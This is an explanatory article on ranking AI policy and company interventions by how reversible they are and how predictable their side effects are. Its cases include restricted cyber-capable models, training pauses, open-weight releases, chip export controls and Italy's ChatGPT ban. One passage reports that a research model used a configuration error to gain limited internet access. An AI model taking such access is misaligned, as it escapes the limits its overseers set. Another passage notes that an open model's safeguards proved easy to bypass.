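# Ranking AI interventions by reversibility and predictability of side effects

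## What does it mean to rank AI interventions this way?

An AI intervention is a decision that changes what AI systems can do, who can use them, or how soon new abilities arrive. This ranking compares such decisions by how easily the decision-maker could undo them and how well anyone can foresee their side effects. Governments, AI companies and funders regularly make these decisions, and their options often differ sharply in both respects.

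Suppose a company has just trained a model that can break into well-defended computer systems. The company can restrict who uses the model, pause the training of its successor, or publish its weights. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who wants to run the model on their own machines needs them. Developers did something close to each of these three things in 2026.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then its newest model, had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of its safety policy. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), such a model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company still planned to release Astra, but to limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according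 to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI can enlarge that group on its own. The main side effect is also easy to predict, since security researchers outside the group have to work without those features.

OpenAI has also paused training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models the company meant to deploy. Another pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. A pause can therefore end quickly, but the lost time cannot be recovered, and OpenAI wrote that meeting its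 new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It is harder to predict what competitors will do during a pause.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model that can build working cyber exploits from start to finish without human help. Nobody can recall weights after their release (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer hosting a model can monitor its use, revoke access, update safeguards or withdraw the model, but loses all these powers over any copy that someone has downloaded. The consequences are also hard to predict. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who write for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, expect the release to strengthen malicious actors significantly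 and to help defenders too. Which effect is larger depends on the choices of people whom Zhipu cannot observe.

### Acts that restrain AI and acts that advance it

An AI capability intervention is a deliberate act that changes what AI systems can do, who can use those abilities, or how soon they arrive. It can restrict capabilities or advance them. Interventions on who can use them vary widely because there are many degrees of access. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a spectrum from closed access through a developer's interface, to gated or researcher-only access, to fully open weights.

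The definition of an intervention should include acts that advance AI as well as acts that restrain it, because a ranking of restrictions alone would leave out the hazards of advancing AI. For example, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. This scheme would deliberately widen access, and a policymaker should ask how reversible it is and how predictable its side effects are, just as they should for a ban.

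It is also unsafe to sort acts into prudent and reckless ones before ranking them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, discusses the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for this policy in a 2002 paper, where he included superintelligence among the technologies worth having early because it would help reduce other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as part of the policy, but he says he may be wrong.

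### Changing capabilities and adapting to them

Much of AI policy falls outside the definition. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sets this boundary by tracing an AI harm from its origin to its final consequences. Someone develops a capability, which then diffuses, or becomes available to various users. Someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and that harm leads to a wider impact. In the paper's running example, a cybercriminal uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into a company's systems. The impact may come later, for instance if the criminal sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state and people die as a result.

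Capability-modifying interventions affect how AI capabilities are developed and spread. A developer may decline to build a system with a certain dangerous ability, make the system more likely to refuse harmful requests, release it in stages, or remove customers who break its terms of service. Adaptation interventions leave both the capability and its spread unchanged and address the effects. Bernardi and colleagues divide them into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more expensive, as when companies keep staff names and contact details from criminals. Defence makes the use less likely to succeed, for instance through anti-phishing training. Remedy limits the damage after the use succeeds, as when a company has already placed some false documents on its servers to mislead intruders. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing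 for a warmer world.

Bernardi and colleagues base their case for adaptation on the weaknesses of capability modification, which becomes less feasible as the cost of reaching a given capability falls and more actors can train strong models. Its safeguards also sometimes fail, and it hinders beneficial uses along with harmful ones. Even so, they present adaptation as a complement to capability modification.

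AI capability interventions, like capability modification, affect how capabilities are developed and diffused. They can expand capabilities as well as restrict them, whereas Bernardi and colleagues are concerned with reducing harm. Some acts both modify a capability and help society adapt to it. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, a limited release through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the trusted defenders who took part found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The programme is an AI capability intervention because Anthropic decided who could use the capability, but it also strengthened society's defences before attackers had similar models.

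Adaptation also affects the ranking indirectly. Bernardi and colleagues argue that it could help society keep the benefits of open release while reducing the harms. An act that looks rash today might look less rash in a society with better defences.

### Two properties, four combinations

A side effect is any consequence of an intervention, good or bad, other than the one the decision-maker chose it for. Reversibility is the degree to which an intervention's effects fade or can be removed once the decision-maker wants them gone. It also depends on how quickly that happens and how much money or effort it takes. Predictability is how narrowly one can bound the sign, size and timing of side effects before acting.

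Researchers who study the behaviour of AI agents use "side effect" in a narrower sense. An article from the Future of Life Institute describes it as a disruption of the agent's surroundings that the agent's objective does not require. A robot that bumps into a vase and breaks it causes a side effect, because it could have gone around, but a cooking robot that breaks eggs for an omelette does not, because the omelette requires them. For AI capability interventions, unavoidable disruptions count as side effects too. A company that blocks dangerous biology questions may be unable to avoid blocking some harmless ones, but this still counts because the people who asked them don't get answers.

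Both properties come in degrees, but two levels of each are enough to show how they combine.

| | Side effects fairly well known beforehand | Side effects poorly known beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Blocking a hosted model's answers on virology | Ordering a company to cut foreign users off from a model |
| Hard to undo | Publishing weights when similar weights are already public | Publishing weights with a hazardous ability that few public models share |

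In the virology example from Bernardi and colleagues, a filter on requests and answers might keep a model from helping bioterrorists, but it may also hinder students who want to learn and scientists who want to combat diseases. This kind of loss is predictable, though its size needs to be estimated. A company that hosts the model can also remove the filter.

An export-control order of June 2026 was also easy to undo, but its reach was much harder to predict. The order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending Fable 5 a request every minute, lost access at 6:59 pm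 Pacific time on 12 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic scheduled Fable 5's return for the next day. Mythos 5 came back at first only for a set of US organisations. Someone who knew only whom the order targeted would not have expected American customers to lose access too.

Publishing weights is always hard to undo, but its side effects are easier to predict in some cases than in others. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and open-weight models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, performed comparably. The relevant quantity is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026*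 calls marginal risk, the extent to which a release increases the risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Anyone who wanted that level of biological knowledge from an open model could already download it. The comparison therefore puts a rough limit on how much the release added to one danger, but it does not cover dangers that OpenAI did not test for.

Fasano and colleagues report that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber ability. They also found its safeguards easy to bypass in their own tests. Earlier open releases are therefore a poor guide to what people will do with GLM-5.3.

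The table determines only which interventions rank first and last. A filter that a company can remove and that has predictable side effects ranks first, and a release that can't be undone and has side effects that are hard to predict ranks last. Whether the export-control order should rank above or below the gpt-oss release depends on how much weight reversibility and predictability each deserve.

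### The lack of a standard ranking

There is no standard ranking of AI interventions by reversibility and predictability of side effects, so anyone who wants one has to build it from ideas developed for other purposes. One reason to care about reversibility comes from environmental economics. As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, Arrow and Fisher showed formally in 1974 that keeping a choice open has value of its own when the consequences are uncertain and new information will arrive. Technology policy contributes the idea of differential technological development, along with Nielsen's warning that well-informed people often disagree about whether a given technology increases or reduces risk. Within AI governance, *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) uses "retained option value" as a qualitative term, not a quantity to calculate, for the practical scope to change course after an institution has committed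 resources.

In 2023, a contributor to an online forum proposed an informal five-level scale for solutions to AI risk, ranked by how much the contributor disliked their side effects. A level 1 solution, the best kind, counters a hostile AI's harmful actions and affects nothing else. A level 2 solution shuts down only those AI projects that are close to producing an uncontrolled superintelligence. Level 3 allows a narrow attack on the economy, such as destroying all GPUs, the chips on which most AI systems run. At level 4, a group of people attacks or outlaws AI research, using power that the solution gives them or that they already hold. A level 5 solution causes an existential catastrophe itself but prevents suffering on a far worse scale.

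The scale doesn't account for reversibility, and this omission matters most at level 4. That level includes both lobbying a government to restrict AI research, which a later government could reverse, and using AI to become dictator of the world, which might last indefinitely. The scale also treats the side effects as known, although nobody has experience of acts this drastic. Its author offered it as a statement of personal preference that people with similar preferences could use.

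Even a careful ranking on both properties would be only one input to a decision. Delaying a model's release by one day, for example, scores well on both but achieves almost nothing. Decision-makers have to assess expected benefit and feasibility separately.

danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, compares interventions by the threat they address. The writer, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, holds that the biggest current danger is AI that improves itself over and over until nobody can contain it. Current open-weight models are too weak to start such a process, on this view, so the necessary step is to stop development at the frontier, and a ban on open weights is not required. Published weights would remain beyond recall even if all of this were right. The disagreement is about which threat matters most, and a ranking by reversibility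 cannot resolve it. Feasibility is a further matter: danielms expects no company to regulate itself and looks to a bill in the US Congress, whose prospects have nothing to do with how easily a later Congress could repeal it.

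## How is reversibility judged?

Revocation and restoration have to be judged separately. Revocation ends the measure, as when a government repeals a rule or a company withdraws a model. Restoration returns the world to roughly where it would have been without the measure. A legislature can repeal a law quickly, but repeal does not reopen a laboratory that closed because of the law. Revocation is easier to check because a repeal or withdrawal usually leaves a public record.

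Reversing an intervention means restoring the world to the state it would have been in without the intervention, which may differ from its state beforehand. If a government lifts a two-year ban on some type of model, the relevant comparison is with the models that developers would have built by then, rather than with the technology of two years earlier.

The word "reversible" can also imply approval. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed environmental studies in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* and found that researchers use both terms normatively as well as descriptively. A ranking of AI interventions should use the term only descriptively, because whether a measure can be undone does not determine whether it is good or harmful.

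### Two ways for effects to disappear

MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, judges an action's reversibility by how much of its effect would remain if the people responsible came to regret it and changed their behaviour. He sets aside the sense in which no action can be undone because, for example, a company that has released a model will always have released it. Reversibility in his sense is a matter of degree, and the effect can shrink in two ways.

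On the first route, the effect fades once the action stops. MichaelA imagines campaigners who draw politicians' attention to an issue, thinking this is probably a good idea but has about a 20% chance of being a bad one. It turns out to be bad, and they stop. Other priorities may then push the issue off the agenda. Or the politicians may stay interested, but they would have become interested eventually anyway, so the campaign accounts for less of their attention over time. Either way, the world with the campaign becomes more like the world without it.

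Something similar happens when a company offers a new AI ability six months before its competitors. Once the competitors offer it too, the early launch makes little difference to what people can do, but whatever people did with the ability in those six months remains.

The second route is for someone to undo the effect. The campaigners could contact the people they persuaded and explain why they themselves have changed their minds. MichaelA expects this route to matter less in most cases, because the examples he thought of either achieved little or seemed to require misleading people. But his examples concern public attention, and a company that hosts its own model has much more control. It can remove a filter that would otherwise have stayed in place for years.

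The filter also shows why persistence and reversibility are different properties. Eckerström Liedholm argues in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions* that very persistent interventions will probably be hard to reverse. This tendency has exceptions, many of them in hosted software.

### Reversibility as a cost

Schubert (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, turns the idea into a quantity. Suppose a group leaves state A for state B. Then:

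reversibility = 1 / (direct cost of returning to A)

If the return costs ten times as much, reversibility is a tenth as high. If return is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. The direct cost covers only the switch itself. For a national park that someone has built on, it includes demolishing the buildings, replanting trees and bringing back animals, but not the tax revenue lost from businesses that have to leave. This keeps reversibility separate from the merits of state B. A government may want to keep a ban because it works well, but that does not make the ban hard to reverse.

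Leaving a state can be much easier or harder than returning to it. Schubert gives the example of a white cloth, which anyone can dye black at any time but which is much harder to make white again. He infers that if a group repeatedly faces the same hard-to-reverse choice, and its probability of taking the step never falls below some fixed level, however low, it will almost certainly take the step if it lasts long enough. At 5% a year, the chance of holding out for 50 years is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The result depends on that fixed minimum, so a group that grows steadily more committed to refusing might avoid the step indefinitely.

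Schubert's definition is simple, but it leaves out time. A return that costs $1 million and takes a day gets the same score as one that costs $1 million and takes ten years. The cost may also be very uncertain. Schubert says, for example, that it is very hard to assess how reversible a decision to abandon norms of integrity would be.

### A scale for buried nuclear waste

Engineers who plan to bury radioactive waste have worked on this problem for decades. Most countries with highly radioactive waste intend to put it deep underground, in a repository that will stay safe without anyone looking after it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) distinguishes the ability to reverse decisions about a repository from the ability to recover the waste. It also distinguishes having either ability from using it, since a country can plan for retrieval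 without intending to retrieve anything.

The full report of the same project, from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2011), contains a six-stage scale of how hard retrieval is.

| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieval requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In storage, before disposal | Little effort, since the store's design allows for it |
| 2 | In an underground disposal cell | Reversing the steps that put it there |
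| 3 | In a sealed cell | Underground preparations |
| 4 | In a sealed zone | Digging out the access galleries again |
| 5 | In a closed repository | New access from the surface and purpose-built facilities |
| 6 | In the repository in the distant future, as the packages degrade | Mining |

No stage on this scale counts as irreversible. Retrieval becomes harder because people keep adding barriers, and each barrier also makes the waste safer without human supervision. A step can therefore be intended to give up some reversibility. The agency asks only that reversal take reasonable effort, and it warns against using retrievability as an excuse to go ahead with a project that nobody has convincingly shown to be safe. The same warning applies to a company that defends a risky launch by saying it can always withdraw the model.

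Experience with retrieval is limited to the easy end of the scale. Operators of WIPP, a US repository, have twice retrieved a waste package because of quality assurance concerns. The agency expects retrieval at the later stages to cost at least as much as disposal did.

AI companies have no agreed scale of this kind, but a hosted model becomes harder to withdraw in comparable stages. Withdrawing it is simple while a few testers are using it. It is harder after other companies have built products on it, and harder still after those companies have dismissed the staff who used to do the model's work.

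### What an assessor should ask

To place a measure on such a scale, an assessor should first find out who has the power to undo it, because that may not be the body that introduced it. In March 2010 the US Department of Energy tried to withdraw its own application for a licence to build a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, but a licensing board refused, ruling that the law required a formal decision on the application's merits. In AI, OpenAI can widen access to Astra's cyber features by itself, but Anthropic could not lift the export-control order on Fable 5.

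The next step is to estimate how long a reversal would take, counting from when the harm starts. A company may need a year to notice a faulty filter and one minute to remove it. To shorten the delay in noticing, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommends that decision-makers consider at fixed points whether to reverse earlier steps, using criteria they agreed on beforehand. It adds that people may see an improvised reversal as arbitrary and lose trust in the decision-maker.

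Reversing an intervention has side effects of its own. Workers who retrieve radioactive waste are exposed to radiation, and the waste must then be stored elsewhere. At the Asse mine in Germany, planners have to consider new storage facilities and possibly a new repository for the waste that retrieval would generate. Withdrawing an AI model could likewise harm people who rely on it.

Even a quick and easy reversal may not undo every effect of an intervention. Restoring a customer's access to a model does not bring back the contracts the customer lost in the meantime. An assessor should list these remaining effects separately, since they can be overlooked when the intervention is easy to revoke.

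Finally, the ability to reverse an intervention may not last. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency warns that war, anarchy or a glaciation could destroy the institutions and records that make it practical to retrieve nuclear waste. Its response includes archives and markers at the site. AI interventions can become irreversible much sooner, for example if the company able to reverse one goes bankrupt, or if the industry that a rule protects becomes strong enough to block repeal. The extreme case is an act that puts someone in power permanently, because it removes the people who could have reversed it.

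### What counts as getting the same thing back

Two assessors can agree on all these facts and still disagree about reversibility because they value different things. Suppose a company permanently retires a chatbot and offers a newer one. A customer who only wants documents translated loses nothing by switching, but one who was attached to the old chatbot has lost it for good.

*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) builds this difference into its definition of reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". Reversibility runs by degrees from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. An assessor has to consider how long the impacts last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how substitutable the affected thing is. Substitutability depends on how much people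 value the thing itself and how much they value its function.

Once the assessor has settled that weighting, Verbruggen measures revocability by revoking costs, which change over time. These costs depend on which substitutes people will accept, so they seem to include at least part of what restoration requires. His account improves on a single cost figure because it makes the choice of substitutes explicit. He does not say whose weighting should prevail, and he holds that cost–benefit analysis works poorly for highly complex decisions, where many trade-offs are not about money.

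### Relative reachability

Computer scientists have tried to measure lost options mathematically. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, presents relative reachability, a measure intended to stop AI agents from causing unnecessary damage. It penalises an agent for every state that its action makes harder to reach than it would have been by default (usually, if the agent had done nothing).

The underlying paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), gives an exact definition of reachability. When the results of actions are certain, the reachability of state s from state x is

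R(x; s) = γ^N

where N is the smallest number of steps from x to s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. If no path exists, R is 0. When results are uncertain, R is the expected value of γ^N under the best available plan. Writing b for the default state, the penalty for ending up in x is the sum over all states s of

max(0, R(b; s) − R(x; s))

so an easier path to one state cannot make up for a harder path to another.

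Suppose a company hosts a model that can be running, suspended with its weights kept, or suspended with every copy of its weights destroyed. Switching between running and suspended takes one step in either direction. Destroying the weights of a suspended model takes one more step, and nobody can reverse it. By default the model keeps running, and γ is 0.9.

| State to be reached | From running (default) | From suspended | From destroyed |
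|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Suspended | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Destroyed | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| **Penalty** | **0** | **0.1** | **1.9** |

Suspension makes the running state slightly harder to reach, for a penalty of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Destruction puts two states out of reach, for a penalty of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Both acts restrain AI, but the penalty for destruction is 19 times as large. If γ were 1, the penalties would be 0 and 2, the number of states that the company can no longer reach in each case.

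The result changes if substitutes are acceptable. Suppose the company could train an equivalent model in 20 steps, and everyone agreed to treat it as the old one. Destruction would then score about 1.67 instead of 1.9. The calculation can't establish whether the new model is equivalent.

Krakovna tested the measure on agents in small simulated grids. In one grid, a box blocked the way to the goal. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, while a longer route left it where it could be moved back. An agent penalized for making its starting state unreachable had no reason to prefer the longer route, because after either route the agent and the box could not both return to where they had started. The agent with the relative reachability penalty took the longer route. In another grid, a sushi dish moved along a restaurant's conveyor belt. The agent that tried to preserve its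 starting state took the dish off the belt, although its task didn't require this. The agent with the relative reachability penalty left the dish alone, since it would have reached the end of the belt without the agent's intervention.

These results support comparing an intervention with what would have happened without it, although that comparison is harder to choose when a government must decide whether to regulate. Krakovna acknowledges that the measure is impractical in realistic settings, which have too many states to consider and no clear default. It also misses harms that don't eliminate any options. In AI policy, the measure is mostly useful as a concept, because it requires assessors to name the states that an act would make unreachable.

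### Chip exports to China

US controls on AI chips are a test of whether repealing a rule restores the earlier state. The United States introduced the controls in 2022 to limit China's access to processors that could support advanced AI and military applications. Nvidia, the leading supplier of these chips, designed a weaker chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. The US government blocked sales of the H20 too for part of 2025, then let them resume. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025).

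This was a partial revocation. Under the January 2026 rule, officials would review H200 applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity that went to US customers, an independent party had to test the chips in the United States, and a 25% tariff applied when the chips passed through the country. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

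Soon after Trump's announcement, ByteDance and Alibaba asked Nvidia about buying the H200, and Nvidia hoped to ship 40,000 to 80,000 chips by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). The plan still needed Beijing's approval. In the preceding months, the Chinese government had barred state-funded data centres and technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips. Asia Financial's *US Begins Reviewing Licences For Sale of H200 Chips to China* reports that officials had discouraged, and in some cases forbidden, leading companies from using even the H20. They were also considering a proposal to make companies buy Chinese chips along with each H200.

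China had still not approved large-scale imports by November 2026. About 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing did not want to rely more heavily on US technology. Buyers turned to intermediaries, and by the end of October the unofficial price of an eight-H200 server had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000).

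Some trade returned. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper series, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. This was about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. A year earlier, quarterly revenue from the H20 was at a low point of about $50 million.

A comparison with the years before the controls is harder. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) puts China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 26% in 2021 and 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025. These figures include all products, so they aren't directly comparable to the 2%. The share can also fall while sales grow. Between 2021 and 2024 it halved, even though revenue from China rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, because Nvidia's sales elsewhere grew faster.

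On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that one day earlier the US Commerce Department had issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres abroad. Vetted Chinese companies could still legally receive the H200 and H20, even though Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

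How much trade returned also depends on which substitutes count. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. If the companies receive them, Nvidia's business in China will look healthy, but China's access to the best chips for training AI models will have recovered much less.

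The controls may also have strengthened China's chip industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese companies have worked harder on their own AI chips since 2022, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has improved significantly but still trails Nvidia. Repealing the controls does not erase what those companies learned. It is unclear how much of this the controls caused, since China might have built up its industry anyway.

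In this case, a partial repeal did not restore the earlier trade within a year, and either a foreign government or a private company could prevent that recovery on its own. The case doesn't establish what a full repeal would have achieved, or whether more trade would return over a longer period.

The decision to allow H200 sales was only partly reversible. Nvidia could stop new shipments with a single decision, but the chips it had already delivered stayed with their buyers, who can keep training models with them.

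## How well can side effects be predicted?

Officials who let a company export chips can estimate fairly well how many it can ship, but they know much less about how many the other country will admit, as the H200 sales to China showed. Calling the effects of such a decision simply "predictable" or "unpredictable" hides this difference, so an assessor should judge each side effect separately and look at several aspects of its predictability.

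### The parts of predictability

It can be hard to predict even whether a side effect would be good or bad. For example, the release of GLM-5.3 could help both attackers and defenders.

Even when we know the direction of a side effect, we may not know its size. A filter on biology questions might block 1% of the harmless ones or 20%. A narrow forecast range is useful only if the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the true values fall inside their 90% ranges. An overconfident forecaster gives ranges that are too narrow, which makes side effects look more predictable than they are.

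Uncertainty also grows with the number of causal steps between the act and the effect. Suppose a government wants to know how banning an AI coding tool would affect hospital software. It has to estimate how many programmers would stop using the tool, how many extra security flaws each would then write, and what share of those flaws would reach hospitals. If each estimate could be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, their product could be off by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Independent errors partly cancel. If they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined range at the same level of confidence is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. But errors often have a common cause, which makes the range closer to 8.

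Some of these steps are decisions by people with their own aims. Programmers can get around a ban, competitors can speed up their work, and a foreign government can retaliate. Past averages predict these choices less well than they predict mechanical effects, because people adapt to the intervention and sometimes to the forecast.

Forecasts tend to improve where feedback arrives quickly. A company can see within hours how many requests a new filter blocks, and after installing several filters it should be able to predict fairly well how many the next one will block. Nobody gets that practice with an effect that takes ten years to appear, such as a change in what students choose to study.

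Comparable cases also help with prediction, but it is often unclear which cases are comparable. For example, software companies had retired many products before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, though few of those products had held long conversations with their users.

### Effects that nobody has listed

A harmful side effect can still be predictable. If a company withdraws a paid model, it will lose revenue, and its accountants can probably estimate how much. But if nobody has thought of an effect, nobody can widen an estimate to allow for it or know what to monitor.

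The legal scholar Kolt writes about "algorithmic black swans", rare and extremely harmful events caused by AI that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. He points out that unknown unknowns are by definition impossible to forecast reliably, and that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss risks they can't easily quantify. He proposes that regulators prepare for harms they can't predict by using a portfolio of varied strategies that are unlikely to fail together, continually testing new ones, and giving more weight to worst-case outcomes.

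An assessor can still estimate how likely a measure is to have unexpected side effects. They are more likely when a measure affects millions of people in many occupations than when it affects twenty testers. The estimate also depends on how often similar measures have had unexpected side effects, and whether anyone has asked those affected what they would lose.

This allowance for surprises should apply to every option, including doing nothing. Otherwise, an assessor could use it to reject any proposal, since nobody can prove that a list of side effects is complete.

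### Collingridge's dilemma

Surprises are most likely when a technology is new, which is also when it is easiest to change. David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can control a technology while it is young, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

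Both halves of the dilemma have much the same cause. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, the effects of a technology become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it on a large scale and make it part of social and economic life. The same process makes the technology harder to remove. For example, a company learns a great deal about its model once a million customers use it, but by then those customers depend on the model.

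The dilemma implies that scores for reversibility and predictability tend to move in opposite directions over time. When a new technology begins to spread, the spread is easy to undo but its side effects are hard to predict. Gradually, it becomes harder to undo and its side effects become easier to predict. Each score therefore needs a date, because an assessment of a hosted model from its first week of testing may be wrong on both scales a year later.

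The dilemma tends to hold, but it has exceptions. Model weights cannot be recalled once they are published, even though little is known about their effects at that point. A filter can also remain easy to remove after years of use.

Collingridge emphasised flexibility more than better forecasts. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions with a low "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy if the decision turns out to be mistaken. He also favoured technologies that tolerate error, meaning that people can find and fix mistakes quickly and lose little from them. In cases including nuclear power, high-rise buildings and the US space shuttle, he found warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. An assessor can check for these signs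 without knowing what a technology's side effects will be.

Collingridge also described how forecasts can mislead even when they come true. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build more power stations. Consumers respond to the larger supply by using more energy, which makes the forecast look correct. A forecaster's record in such a field is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened under a different policy.

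Genus and Stirling report the criticism that the Collingridge dilemma distinguishes too simply between early and late stages, because people can also reshape a technology midway through its development. They add that Collingridge never explained how to identify the people a technology will affect before it affects them. Assessors have the same difficulty when they try to list side effects.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

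Two economists have measured some of the side effects of an early restriction on AI. On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT because OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. The block began the next day, and the authority lifted it in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how Italy's ban on ChatGPT affected programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. They used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in similar countries without a ban from the change in Italy after the ban. A year later they replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which came to a very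 different conclusion.

| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user published a software release that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day, such as submitting code |
| Effect of the ban | About 50% lower for two business days, among users with an organisational affiliation | No significant change overall; about 10% higher for two business days among less experienced users |

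The 50% figure in the earlier version reflects a small absolute change. On an average day, about 2.4% of users with an organisational affiliation published a release, and the ban lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their output did not change significantly. The effect disappeared by the third business day, and users without an affiliation showed none.

In the later version, users did some productive work on about 23% of days. The ban raised this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the true overall effect could easily be zero. Less experienced users, defined by Kreitmeir and Raschky as those with accounts created in 2017 or later, produced more, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks).

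Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT because its wrong answers had been wasting their time. They cite a test of 517 programming questions in which ChatGPT answered 52% incorrectly and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The overall result also depends on whether the analysis allows output in Italy and in the other countries to follow different steady trends. The main analysis does, although these trends are hard to estimate from eight working days. Without them, overall output rises by a statistically significant 1.2 percentage points and the overall fall in closed issues disappears. The gain for less experienced users appears in both analyses.

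A regulator in March 2023 might reasonably have predicted that a ban would make programmers less productive. Two economists with detailed data first found a large fall in productivity on one measure, then a year later found no overall fall on another. Since even the direction of the effect was hard to establish afterwards, nobody should claim to have known it beforehand. The size of the effect was easier to bound, because GitHub Copilot, a separate coding assistant, and the chatbots Claude and Bard remained available.

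Evasion of the ban was much more predictable. The simplest methods were a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Kreitmeir and Raschky used data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. Google's index of searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points above that estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are entry points that firewalls have trouble detecting, rose by 9% to 10%, while ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

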